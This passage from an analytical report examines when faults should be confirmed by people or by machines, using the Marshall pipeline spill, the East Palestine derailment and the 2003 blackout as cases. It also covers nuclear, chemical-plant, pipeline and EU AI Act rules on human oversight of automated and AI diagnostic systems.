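Faults can go uncounted when alarms are rejected, and also when faulty equipment never raises an alarm. Random inspection can cover this silent equipment too. Australia's Clean Energy Regulator inspects randomly selected home batteries, and *Regulator warns battery installers* (Howland, 2026) reports that the regulator judged 61.19% of them substandard. This is not a fault rate, because a substandard installation is not necessarily about to fail. But random selection lets the regulator estimate how common poor work is among all the installations it samples from, which it could not do by visiting only the homes whose owners had complained.

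## Accident investigations

Dispatch records omit most of the faults that nobody visited. Accident investigators reconstruct a few of them in detail from sensor logs, recorded calls and interviews. In two of the three cases below, the equipment indicated a real fault and nobody acted in time. In the third, a relay misdiagnosed a healthy power line as faulty and disconnected it.

### The oil spill at Marshall

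On 25 July 2010, a 30-inch oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge broke open in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. According to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), staff in Enbridge's Edmonton control room did not recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours. By then about 843,000 gallons had escaped.

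The control room had software that calculated how much oil should be flowing through each section and compared the result with flow meter readings. If too much oil was missing, the software raised a leak alarm, and a specialist analyst advised the operator whether the alarm was real.

Oil can also seem to go missing from a sound pipe. If the pressure falls low enough, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid, which engineers call column separation. The gap is usually harmless, and operators close it by pumping in more oil. A rupture produces the same low pressure, missing volume and signs of vapour, because it also empties part of the pipe. Operators then need to stop pumping, since more oil would feed the leak. The software could not tell a rupture from a harmless gap, because its calculations were reliable only for a pipe full of liquid.

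| Time | What the system indicated | What staff concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58–6:05 p.m. | Sudden loss of pressure at Marshall, automatic shutdown of the pump station, severe leak alarm | Column separation and the effects of a planned shutdown |
| 4:04–5:03 a.m. | Repeated leak alarms, almost no pressure beyond Marshall, little oil arriving | Column separation, so keep pumping |
| 7:20–7:52 a.m. | More leak alarms, pressure still close to zero | Column separation, though the operator suspected a leak |
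| 10:16 a.m. | Pressure drop visible in the previous day's records | No need to send anyone to look |
| 11:17 a.m. | Phone call from a gas company worker who had seen oil in a creek | Rupture |

The pipe broke while an operator was stopping the pumps at the start of a planned ten-hour shutdown, which disturbs the pressure even when the pipe is intact. The leak alarm then cleared within minutes, which reassured the operators, but it clears after any shutdown because there is no longer any flow to compare. The operator who took over that evening heard nothing about the alarms.

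The pipeline controller restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. Almost an hour later, he was pumping about 396,000 gallons an hour, but only 71,062 gallons had reached the terminal at Sarnia. He told the terminal operator that either the line had drained during the shutdown or it was leaking.

### Why staff set aside the ten-minute rule

Enbridge already had a rule for this situation. In 1991, its control room staff had attributed signs of a rupture in Minnesota to column separation and faulty instruments, and kept pumping for more than an hour. The company then told its regulator that operators would shut down and isolate a line if they could not explain an abnormality within ten minutes. By 2010, the rule also covered suspected column separation. If the separation had not cleared after ten minutes, the rule required the operator to shut down the line and the shift lead to have field staff check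 for a leak.

During the first restart, another operator referred the shift lead to a draft procedure she had used earlier that year. It allowed staff to estimate how long a known gap would take to fill and to start the ten-minute limit only after that time. The shift lead estimated that the gap would take 20 minutes to fill. Enbridge had not approved the draft, but staff were already used to exceeding the limit when they thought they knew the cause. They also expected a difficult start because an upstream pump station was out of service.

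The rule applied to unexplained conditions, and the analyst had supplied an explanation. When a supervisor had to decide whether to allow a second restart, the analyst called the leak alarm "false" because the software was unreliable when a line contained vapour. But the alarm's unreliability was not evidence that the pipe was sound. Enbridge had instructed analysts in writing to report that the software showed column separation but was not reliable, and to leave the decision about starting the line to the operator. The NTSB concluded that the analyst had in effect become the team's leader, although nobody had given him that role.

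The two restarts pumped about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the spill. If the oil entered at a steady rate, shutting the line down ten minutes after the morning's first alarm and not restarting it would have prevented about 550,000 gallons from spilling, or 65% of the total. The ten-minute rule would have helped less the previous evening, because the line was already shut down. At that point, the control room needed to search for the leak and prohibit restarts.

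### Checks that could have found the leak

The control room already had evidence against column separation. It is most common where a pipeline crosses high ground, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. Staff had attributed only three leak alarms on this line to column separation in the previous year, none of them near Marshall. On the morning after the rupture, an operator on the next shift looked through the earlier pressure records and noticed the sudden drop. A desk check that started from these records rather than from the analyst's explanation might have led to the right diagnosis before the first restart.

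Because of the operator's finding, a shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager didn't think it was necessary, partly because nobody had phoned to report a spill, and he was willing to allow a third start.

Residents had been calling the emergency number since 9:25 p.m. Firefighters had searched for the source of the smell with gas detectors, which would probably not have registered crude oil unless held very close to it. They found nothing and did not call Enbridge. Residents made seven more calls over the next 14 hours, but the dispatchers sent nobody because the fire department had already investigated.

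Once the gas company worker called, staff closed the valves on either side of the rupture in about a minute. Faster valves, the subject of a later federal rule, would therefore have made little difference without a faster diagnosis.

### What a stricter rule would cost

A stricter rule would also stop many intact pipelines. In 2010, Enbridge's analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about leak alarms per 12-hour shift, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. If each call led to a stop and a field check costing 10,000 dollars (a figure assumed for illustration), the annual cost would be 12 to 31 million dollars. The Marshall clean-up had cost more than 767 million dollars by 2012, so checking every alarm would pay for itself if it prevented one such spill every 25 to 65 years.

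But the 1991 spill was twice as large and reportedly cost only $7.5 million to clean up. With a loss of that size, checking every alarm would cost far more than it saved. A narrower rule is easier to justify, such as another Enbridge procedure that told staff to treat a leak as confirmed if more than 10% of the pumped volume failed to arrive. During the first restart the shortfall was around 80%, so even a much higher limit would have stopped the pumps.

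### The hot bearing at East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train with 149 cars derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing on the 23rd car overheated. Three tank cars of hazardous material broke open and fed a fire. About 2,100 residents were under an evacuation order for five days.

Railways use trackside infrared detectors to look for failing bearings by measuring how much hotter each bearing is than the outside air. A healthy bearing usually reads 20 to 25°F above air temperature, according to the U.S. Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024).

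| Time | Detector | Reading above air temperature | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:45–4:16 p.m. | LaCarne, Sandusky, Vermilion, Olmstead Falls | 40–44°F | None |
| 5:14–6:38 p.m. | Cleveland (two), Twinsburg | 21–27°F | None |
| 7:13 p.m. | Rootstown | 43°F | None |
| 7:47 p.m. | Sebring | 38°F | None |
| 8:13 p.m. | Salem | 103°F | Non-critical, to an analyst |
| 8:52 p.m. | East Palestine | 253°F | Critical, to the crew and an analyst |

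The first nine readings did not rise steadily. Several were above the normal range, but they fell to 25°F and 21°F in Cleveland, where the train was running at about 20 miles an hour. The rise began somewhere between Sebring and Salem. As the train passed the Salem detector, a security camera not owned by the railway recorded flames and sparks from the bearing.

Norfolk Southern's system sent a radio warning directly to the crew only when a bearing was more than 200°F above air temperature. Three lesser conditions produced a non-critical alert:

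- a reading between 170°F and 200°F
- a bearing at least 115°F hotter than the one at the other end of the axle
- a sudden jump, or a rising trend over several detectors

These alerts went only to an analyst, who decided whether to contact the crew. The Salem reading was too low for the first two conditions but counted as a jump. After such an alert, the analyst was supposed to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the operations centre. The company set no time limit for these steps and did not require the train to stop. An inspection was compulsory only when readings from several detectors showed a trend.

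One analyst, working from home, covered the entire network during each 12-hour shift. PBS reports that the analyst on duty had no formal lunch or bathroom breaks. At 8:13 p.m. he was handling critical alerts on three other trains and did not notice the alert from Salem.

The next detector, 19 miles farther on, registered the critical temperature at 8:52:45, and the crew heard the radio warning 34 seconds later. The engineer was already slowing the train for a red signal. The bearing failed about a third of a mile past the detector, and the derailment brought the train to a stop about a minute after the warning.

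### What other rules would have changed

The crew responded to the final alarm as fast as anyone could expect. A call from the analyst could have stopped the train earlier, during the 39 minutes between Salem and East Palestine.

After the accident, the six largest railways agreed to stop any train with a bearing more than 170°F above air temperature and to place detectors an average of 15 miles apart. Fortune (2024) points out that neither measure seems likely to have prevented this derailment. It also reports that Norfolk Southern was already using the 170°F limit, but the Federal Railroad Administration found that this limit only alerted the analyst.

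| Rule | Likely effect on this train |
|---|---|
| Stop above 170°F | None, because 103°F is below the limit and 253°F was already critical |
| Detectors 15 miles apart on average | None, because the last two gaps already averaged 15 miles |
| No gap longer than 15 miles | Perhaps a warning seven minutes earlier |
| A second analyst | Someone might have noticed the alert, but no rule required a stop |
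| Stop and inspect after a sudden jump | Up to 39 minutes more to find the bearing |

A maximum gap of 15 miles between detectors could have helped because it would have put one near New Waterford, where another security camera recorded the bearing glowing at 8:46 p.m. If the temperature rose evenly with distance after Salem, the reading there would have been about 220°F, enough to trigger a critical alarm with more than four miles left to stop the train. If most of the rise came later, the reading could have been below the limit.

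Norfolk Southern has since put two analysts on duty and plans to add a third, according to PBS. Two people can handle more simultaneous alerts, but they still need to know when to stop a train. In a 2023 safety advisory, the Federal Railroad Administration recommended that railways re-examine their temperature limits, consider using real-time trends as grounds for inspection and make sure the responsible staff are properly trained. Trains' *FRA encourages railroads to make better use of hot bearing detector data* reports that the agency later drafted a second supplement urging railways to collect, analyse and act on detector data. These are only recommendations, and the agency did not regulate such detectors at the time of its accident report.

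### Stops that find a healthy bearing

Infrared detectors can overestimate a bearing's temperature as well as underestimate it. Amsted Rail, a bearing manufacturer, studied bearings that railways removed between 2001 and 2007 after detectors flagged them. Inspectors found no defect in nearly 40%. The share of needless stops could be higher, because a crew that stops a train and finds nothing wrong may leave the bearing in place, or lower, if the inspections missed some defects.

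Stopping for every sudden jump in temperature would presumably add false alarms, since a jump can occur at a fairly low reading. Whether these stops are worthwhile depends on the cost of a derailment. The NTSB's *Recent accident history of hot box detector data management* covers nine derailments between 1976 and 1981 in which a detector had already identified the overheated bearing. Property damage averaged 533,000 dollars at the prices of the time. At that level of damage, stops costing 10,000 dollars each would pay for themselves if at least 1 in 53 prevented a derailment.

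Much weaker evidence justifies stopping a train that carries dangerous chemicals. If a derailment would cost 50 million dollars on average, stopping would be justified even if only one in 5,000 alerts were real. A railway could therefore use a lower temperature limit for such trains and tolerate more needless stops. It would need its own definition of a dangerous train, because the East Palestine train had 20 tank cars of hazardous material but did not meet the federal definition of a high-hazard flammable train.

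### The relay on the Sammis–Star line

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) reports that 61,800 megawatts of load were lost and that some parts of the United States had no power for two days. The decisive event was the loss of the Sammis–Star line in Ohio at 4:05:57 p.m. Failures then began to spread beyond northeastern Ohio, according to the North American Electric Reliability Council's report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*.

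The line was heavily loaded but had no short circuit. A protective relay disconnected it because the relay estimated the distance to a fault from the ratio of voltage to current:

apparent impedance = voltage / current

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio of voltage to current falls. If a nearby fault cuts voltage to 20% of normal and raises current to five times normal, the ratio drops to 4% of its usual value. A distant fault lowers it less, so a relay that also serves as a backup for faults on neighbouring lines must trip at a higher ratio, which a severe overload can also produce. For example, if an overload lowers voltage to 90% of normal and doubles the current, the ratio is 45% of its usual value, and a relay set to trip below 50% will disconnect a healthy line.

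Nobody could have checked this diagnosis before the relay acted. Backup relays typically wait a second or so to let equipment closer to the fault clear it first, but an operator needs minutes to investigate. Requiring an operator's approval would leave every real short circuit connected for those minutes, risking fire, injury and damaged equipment.

Operators had to act earlier to make a difference, while the line was overloaded but still in service. They could have reduced the load by disconnecting some customers, but only if they recognised the danger. The Council's report lists poor operator training and a lack of tools for visualising the state of the system among the weaknesses that had also contributed to earlier blackouts.

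An automatic check is a better safeguard for the relay itself. In an overload, voltage and current rise and fall almost together, while in a short circuit the current lags well behind the voltage. A relay that also measures this lag can often distinguish the two. This check would have kept the Sammis–Star line connected for longer, but the line might still have failed soon afterwards because overloaded lines heat up and sag.

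The case also shows how much the harm from a false trip can vary. Normally the loss of one line does little harm because other lines take over its load. When those lines are already close to their limits, a false trip can start a cascade. Engineers who estimate F, the harm from acting on healthy equipment, from ordinary days will therefore set backup relays to trip too readily on days when the lines are heavily loaded.

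### What accident reports leave out

Investigators rarely write reports about alarms that staff handled correctly. Suppose a control room receives 2,000 alarms in a year, four of them real. Staff recognise three of the real faults and reject 1,990 of the 1,996 false alarms, so they catch 75% of real faults and wrongly confirm only 0.3% of false alarms. The fourth real fault becomes a disaster and the subject of a long report. The report contains neither percentage, so readers could easily conclude that the staff were careless. Both figures are necessary to decide whether human confirmation is worth keeping.

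The nine hot-bearing derailments have the same limitation. They show that railways sometimes failed to act on a correct detection, but not how many trains were stopped in time. Needless interventions are even less visible. A six-hour pipeline shutdown caused by a false alarm costs the owner money but does not lead to an accident investigation, so safety rules based only on accidents will tend to favour stopping.

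Hindsight also makes the true diagnosis look more obvious than it was. Readers of the Marshall report know from the first page that the pipe had broken, whereas the operators had to interpret the alarms while dealing with a closed pump station, an inspection device inside the pipe and a valve that had lost communication. The NTSB considered it natural for them to assume column separation, because they often saw such alarms and rarely saw a rupture.

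Pipeline expert Kuprewicz estimated that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false, according to Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*. The estimate is informal, but it indicates what the operators may have expected. If the evidence during the first restart was ten times as likely after a rupture as after column separation, it would have raised the chance of a rupture from 1% to only about 9%. The operators could have been right to think column separation more likely, but a 9% chance of a rupture easily justifies stopping the pumps to check.

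All three accidents involved fixed limits or physical calculations, not software that had learned from data. They are therefore better evidence about staffing, procedures and alarm limits than about the errors of newer diagnostic tools. PG&E's reviews of its 2025 ignitions, discussed earlier, are more recent, but the mistakes in those cases were made by patrols, which missed damage before power was restored.

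Companies can fill some of these gaps with records they already have. A railway could apply a proposed stopping rule to a year of stored detector readings and count the failing bearings it would have caught and the healthy trains it would have stopped. A pipeline company could replay old alarms to operators who don't know the outcome, mixing the few real leaks with ordinary shutdowns and column separations. If most operators also kept pumping in the Marshall case, making the pumps stop automatically after ten minutes would be a better remedy than replacing the staff.

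## What safety standards and laws require

Rules assign the decision to a person or a machine mostly according to how quickly a fault can do harm. When a fault can cause serious harm within minutes, regulators generally want a machine to respond. They allow a person to decide when there is more time, and some rules expect a person to do so.

### Thirty minutes without an operator

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) oversees nuclear sites in Great Britain. According to ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, safety systems should start automatically for fast-acting faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes. The plant should then stay safe for about 30 minutes without any action by its operators.

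ONR bases this figure on the reasoning that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. The figure does not come from measuring how long a diagnosis takes. The rule applies to designers and does not require operators to wait. Designers must, for example, provide enough cooling water that nobody has to start a pump early on.

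A designer who wants to rely on a manual action has to compare three times, all counted from the moment the control room learns that a safety system is needed:

- a is when the operators have diagnosed the fault and are ready to act.
- b is how long the action takes.
- c is the latest time at which the safety system can start and still make the plant safe.

The manual action is acceptable if the larger of a and 30 minutes, plus b, is less than c. Suppose operators need 20 minutes to diagnose a fault (a) and 5 to act (b). They would probably finish after 25 minutes, but the designer has to assume 35. If the system must start within 45 minutes (c), the designer can rely on the operators. If it must start within 30, the designer should make the start automatic, even though the operators would probably be in time.

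Regulators disagree about when the 30 minutes begin. ONR counts from the first indication to the operator, while the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts from the event that caused the fault. If sensors take five minutes to detect a fault and the plant first needs operator action 33 minutes after the fault began, the design meets the European figure but gives operators only 28 minutes by ONR's count.

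Work outside the control room takes longer, and the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 60 minutes as a possible minimum. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation has no such figure, but expects designers to allow at least 30 minutes for diagnosis in the control room and then add the time for instructions, travel and the work itself. For example, 30 minutes for diagnosis, 5 for instructions, 15 for the walk and 15 to close a valve add up to 65 minutes.

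ONR accepts shorter times when there is little to diagnose. A crane driver, for example, is already watching the load, can recognise the few possible faults and always responds by stopping the crane. Owners of existing plants can also argue for an earlier manual action, but must show why an automatic one is not reasonably practicable.

Operators may start a safety system before it starts automatically. They should not be able to switch off one that is working correctly while the signal that triggered it continues. This is almost the opposite of sign-off, because a person can add a protective action but cannot veto one. The arrangement leads to some needless shutdowns but protects against a wrong diagnosis by the operators. That makes sense for a reactor, where M, the harm from leaving a real fault uncorrected, can be enormous.

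### Counting on an operator's response to an alarm

Chemical plants and refineries have no single figure like the 30 minutes. The international standard IEC 61511 covers their automatic safety systems and how much engineers may rely on other safeguards. Engineers often apply it through layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each safeguard fails.

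An operator's response to an alarm counts as a safeguard only if the operator has time to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem and complete the action before harm occurs. The alarm must also be independent of whatever caused the problem. Suppose a tank will overflow 25 minutes after a high-level alarm. The operator needs 2 minutes to notice the alarm and 10 to find out which valve has stuck, and a field worker needs 10 to close another valve by hand. That leaves 3 minutes. If the alarm came 10 minutes later, the engineers should not count the response as a safeguard and should install an automatic shut-off.

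The usual credit is a failure probability of 0.1, meaning that the operator prevents nine out of ten accidents. IEC 61511 limits the credit for an ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction in risk, so an alarm from that system can hardly be given more. If a valve sticks once in ten years, this credit implies that the tank will overflow once in 100 years, but it will overflow once in 20 years if operators actually fail half the time.

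Atkinson (2015) reports in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* that LOPA studies often use 0.1 without evidence for it. He tested a questionnaire that industry guidance recommends for rating how useful alarms are. Qualified operators from a British plant worked through realistic simulator exercises and placed each alarm in one of five categories, ranging from "action required" to "nuisance". Thirteen of them rated the 28 alarms in one exercise, and six rated the 23 in another.

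The operators hardly agreed, scoring 0.18 and 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions. For one alarm, the ratings ranged from "action" to "little use". The questionnaire results do not show how often operators respond correctly, so a plant cannot use them to defend the figure of 0.1, though it could still be about right.

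A plant could instead count correct responses in a simulator. It would need about 35 without a failure to be reasonably confident that the failure probability is below 0.1, and the operators would have to be as busy as they are on a bad day. Plants can also make correct responses more likely. In *Maximizing the Reliability of Operator Response to Alarms*, the safety consultancy exida draws on the alarm standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 to recommend checking that every alarm is meaningful and preparing a response procedure.

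### Sensor voting

When there is no time for a person to confirm a fault, a plant can confirm it in a fraction of a second by having several sensors vote on whether to shut down. A two-out-of-two arrangement requires both sensors to indicate danger, while two-out-of-three requires any two of the three.

Engineers classify sensor failures as safe or dangerous. In a safe failure, the sensor indicates danger when there is none. Safe failures occur at a rate of λ per year, and repair takes R years. In a dangerous failure, the sensor would not respond to real danger. Dangerous failures occur at a rate of λ_D per year and stay hidden until the next test. Tests are T years apart.

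| Arrangement | Spurious trips per year | Chance of not acting when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λ | λ_D T/2 |
| Two out of two | 2λ²R | λ_D T |
| Two out of three | 6λ²R | (λ_D T)² |

With two out of two, a spurious trip requires one sensor to fail, which happens at a rate of 2λ, and the other to fail before anyone repairs the first, which has a probability of about λR. The spurious trip rate is therefore about 2λ²R. With three sensors, the first failure occurs at a rate of 3λ and either of the other two can follow, so the rate is about 3λ × 2λR, or 6λ²R.

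A hidden failure is equally likely to begin at any time between tests, so on average it lasts half the interval, and the average chance that one sensor has a hidden failure is λ_D T/2. A two-out-of-two system fails to act if either sensor has a hidden failure, which doubles the chance. A two-out-of-three system fails to act only if at least two sensors have hidden failures. These formulas are approximations for failures that are rare and independent.

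Suppose a sensor wrongly indicates danger once every 20 years (λ = 0.05), repair takes about a week (R = 0.02), dangerous failures occur once every 50 years (λ_D = 0.02), and the plant tests its sensors every year. For the last two columns, suppose also that 5% of failures of each kind have a cause that affects all the sensors at once, such as frost or a calibration mistake.

| Arrangement | Spurious trip once in | Fails when needed | Spurious trip once in, with shared cause | Fails when needed, with shared cause |
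|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 20 years | 1% | 20 years | 1% |
| Two out of two | 10,000 years | 2% | 390 years | 1.95% |
| Two out of three | 3,300 years | 0.04% | 360 years | 0.09% |

A 5% share makes spurious trips nine times as frequent in the two-out-of-three arrangement and doubles its chance of not acting. About 90% of its spurious trips then come from the shared cause. Repairing sensors in a day instead of a week would lengthen the interval between spurious trips only from about 360 years to 390. Using sensors that work on different physical principles would help much more.

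The formulas also assume that somebody notices a single false vote and repairs the sensor. If nobody does until the annual test, independent failures alone will cause a spurious trip about once every 130 years.

Requiring two sensors to agree can be worse than relying on one. Suppose real danger arises once in ten years, a spurious trip costs 200,000 dollars and a failure to act costs 50 million. If the sensors fail independently, the average yearly cost is 60,000 dollars with one sensor, 100,000 when two sensors must both agree, and about 2,100 when any two of three must agree. Requiring both of two sensors to agree prevents nearly all spurious trips but misses twice as many real dangers, so it is cheaper than one sensor only if a failure to act costs less than about 50 times as much as a spurious trip. A human reviewer who rejects too many real faults has a similar effect.

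Voting among sensors confirms a reading without identifying its cause. Three accurate pressure sensors at Marshall would all have shown low pressure, whether the pipe had broken or only contained a gap in the oil.

### Closing the valves on a broken pipeline

American law allows more human judgement on pipelines. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates them, has pointed to two slow responses in 2010. It puts the response time at 95 minutes for PG&E, whose gas line exploded in San Bruno, California, and 18 hours for Enbridge at Marshall.

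PHMSA's April 2022 rule *Pipeline Safety* requires rupture-mitigation valves or an equivalent technology on most new and entirely replaced pipelines at least six inches in diameter. These valves close automatically or by remote control. The requirement does not cover most older pipelines until their owners replace them.

The rule separates a possible rupture from an identified one. Under Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of potential rupture* (2025), the response on a gas line begins when the operating company learns of a warning sign, whether from its own control room, a field worker, a firefighter or a member of the public. Alabama Public Service Commission's *Valve Rule Gas Only* (2023) lists the main signs:

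- an unexplained pressure loss of 10% within 15 minutes
- an unexplained change in flow, pressure or the working of equipment
- a large release of gas, a fire or an explosion

The company must then work out, as soon as practicable, whether the pipe has really broken. The Louisiana Administrative Code's *Transmission Lines* (2024), which repeats the federal wording, requires the company to close the valves "as soon as practicable but within 30 minutes of rupture identification", so the 30-minute limit starts only when the company concludes that the pipe has broken.

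If the pressure falls at 2:00 p.m. and the control room concludes at 2:25 that the pipe has ruptured, the valves must close by 2:55. If the control room takes until 5:00, the deadline moves to 5:30. A regulator could argue that three hours was longer than practicable, but there is no fixed limit on how long confirmation can take. The 30-minute limit alone would not have prevented the long delay at Marshall.

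The 2020 proposal for this rule had a stricter definition of a rupture, based partly on a 10% change in flow or pressure within 15 minutes. The Liquid Pipeline Associations (2020) asked PHMSA to let companies set their own criteria for identifying a rupture in their written procedures. The final rule treats a pressure loss like this as a reason to investigate and leaves those criteria to the company. That avoids needless closures during ordinary changes in flow, but a company with vague criteria can spend a long time investigating.

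The company must contact the local 911 centre as soon as it learns of a potential rupture, without waiting for confirmation. This takes little effort, and at Marshall it could have connected the control room's alarms with the residents' calls about the smell.

The rule also allows valves to close without a person's involvement. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a company that uses automatic valves on a liquid pipeline to model the flow in advance, including the highest flow it expects, to show that the valves will close in time. For a manual valve, according to the Alabama commission's presentation, the 30 minutes include the time for collecting tools, driving in heavy traffic, walking to the valve and turning it. A company may plan to leave a valve open for longer if closing it would endanger the public, but it must notify PHMSA and agree on procedures with emergency responders beforehand.

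The rule has become narrower since 2022. According to the Alabama Public Service Commission (2023), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit struck it down for gathering lines, which collect gas from wells, on 16 May 2023. PHMSA later amended the rule to match the decision.

In April 2026, PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026) proposed giving companies 90 days instead of 14 to get rupture valves working after a new section enters service. PHMSA estimates that this would save the industry $20,877 a year and expects no harm to safety, but a new pipeline could operate for almost three months without working rupture valves. The proposal would not change the 30-minute limit. It is part of a package of 40 rule changes, and National Law Review's *PHMSA Issues Multiple Rulemakings* (2026) gives 23 June as the deadline for comments. The eCFR (2026), the government's online edition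 of the federal code, still contained the sections on notification and response in mid-August.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists these systems, including safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. This category does not include railways or oil pipelines, although separate product rules may cover AI in trains and machinery.

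The Act's preamble describes a safety component as one that directly protects infrastructure, people or property but is not necessary for the system to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. An AI system that disconnects a broken power line would probably qualify, while one that only ranks old pipes for replacement probably would not. The Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so it does not cover ordinary sensor voting or most protective relays.

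Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

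None of these requires a person to approve every action. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 requires confirmation only when an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face. Two people must then normally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. There is no equivalent requirement for infrastructure, which suggests that the legislators did not intend one.

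A utility could therefore probably let AI-based FLISR software operate switches by itself, as long as operators can monitor, stop and reverse its actions. With devices as fast as PG&E's, operators would provide oversight by deciding when to enable them, disabling them if they malfunction and reviewing what they did.

A warning about automation bias in the provider's manual may achieve little on its own, since a warning alone did little for participants in the 2008 AutoCAMS experiment. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and that training could include practice with actual failures.

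These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the Annex III list, which includes critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so some diagnostic software could stay outside Article 14 for years.

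### Guidance on AI in control rooms

In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries issued joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), is voluntary.

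The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They say advice from software that only recommends maintenance can go through the owner's normal process for approving changes. For software that directly influences control, where a problem can escalate before anyone notices it, they suggest adding points at which a person can intervene, triggered by safety limits or by readings from other sensors.

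The agencies are stricter about language models. They conclude that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models can invent plausible but false information. This would rule out letting a language-model agent decide by itself whether to keep a leaking pipeline in service, but not using one to collect evidence for the operator.

CISA and its partners also warn that false alarms can cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators. They advise owners to compare the expected number of false alarms with the base rate of real faults. They recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. Such checks would give a reviewer some independent grounds for rejecting a diagnosis.

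The guidance does not specify an error rate or response time at which a person becomes necessary. One reason it gives for keeping people involved is that AI may be too slow for some control tasks, but a person is usually slower. If the AI fails, the agencies recommend falling back on conventional automation or manual control. An owner could follow both this advice and the nuclear rule by leaving fast protective actions to simple automatic devices and using AI to advise on slower ones.

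Grid operators seem to be taking a similar approach. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning as support for operators, who receive recommendations and make the decisions. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the grid, has also issued a white paper on AI in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper links interest in these tools to the growing complexity of the power system. The white paper is not a reliability standard, so it does not require utilities to have an operator approve each diagnosis.

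### Isolation that protects repair crews

A crew has to make equipment safe before touching it, whether a person or an automated system diagnosed the fault. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's lockout rule covers most industrial machines. Workers shut the machine down, disconnect every energy source, and attach locks or tags to keep anyone from reconnecting them. They then release any stored energy, such as pressure or a raised weight, and verify that the machine is isolated before starting work. Normally only the worker who attached a lock may remove it.

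A separate rule for power lines requires similar steps. Before a crew treats a line as dead, somebody must open the switches that could supply it and tag them to warn others not to close them. The crew then tests for voltage and connects the line to earth, which protects the workers if power returns by mistake.

A utility that stops requiring sign-off for FLISR's automatic isolation must still keep its tags, tests and earthing. Even after the software has remotely opened the switches on both sides of a fault, a customer's generator or solar panels could energise the section. The software could also close a switch again while people are working on the line unless somebody has blocked it from doing so.

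These steps do not confirm the diagnosis either. A voltage test shows that a section is dead, but it would show the same if the software had isolated the wrong section. A crew that locates buried cables and supports the sides of a trench can work safely and still find a pipe with no fault.

The time for protective steps should not count as confirmation delay, since the crew needs it for every intervention. It is part of the repair if the diagnosis is right, and adds to F, the cost of acting on healthy equipment, if it is wrong. An owner who counted this time as part of checking would overestimate how much time removing the check could save, and might be tempted to cut a step that protects the crew.
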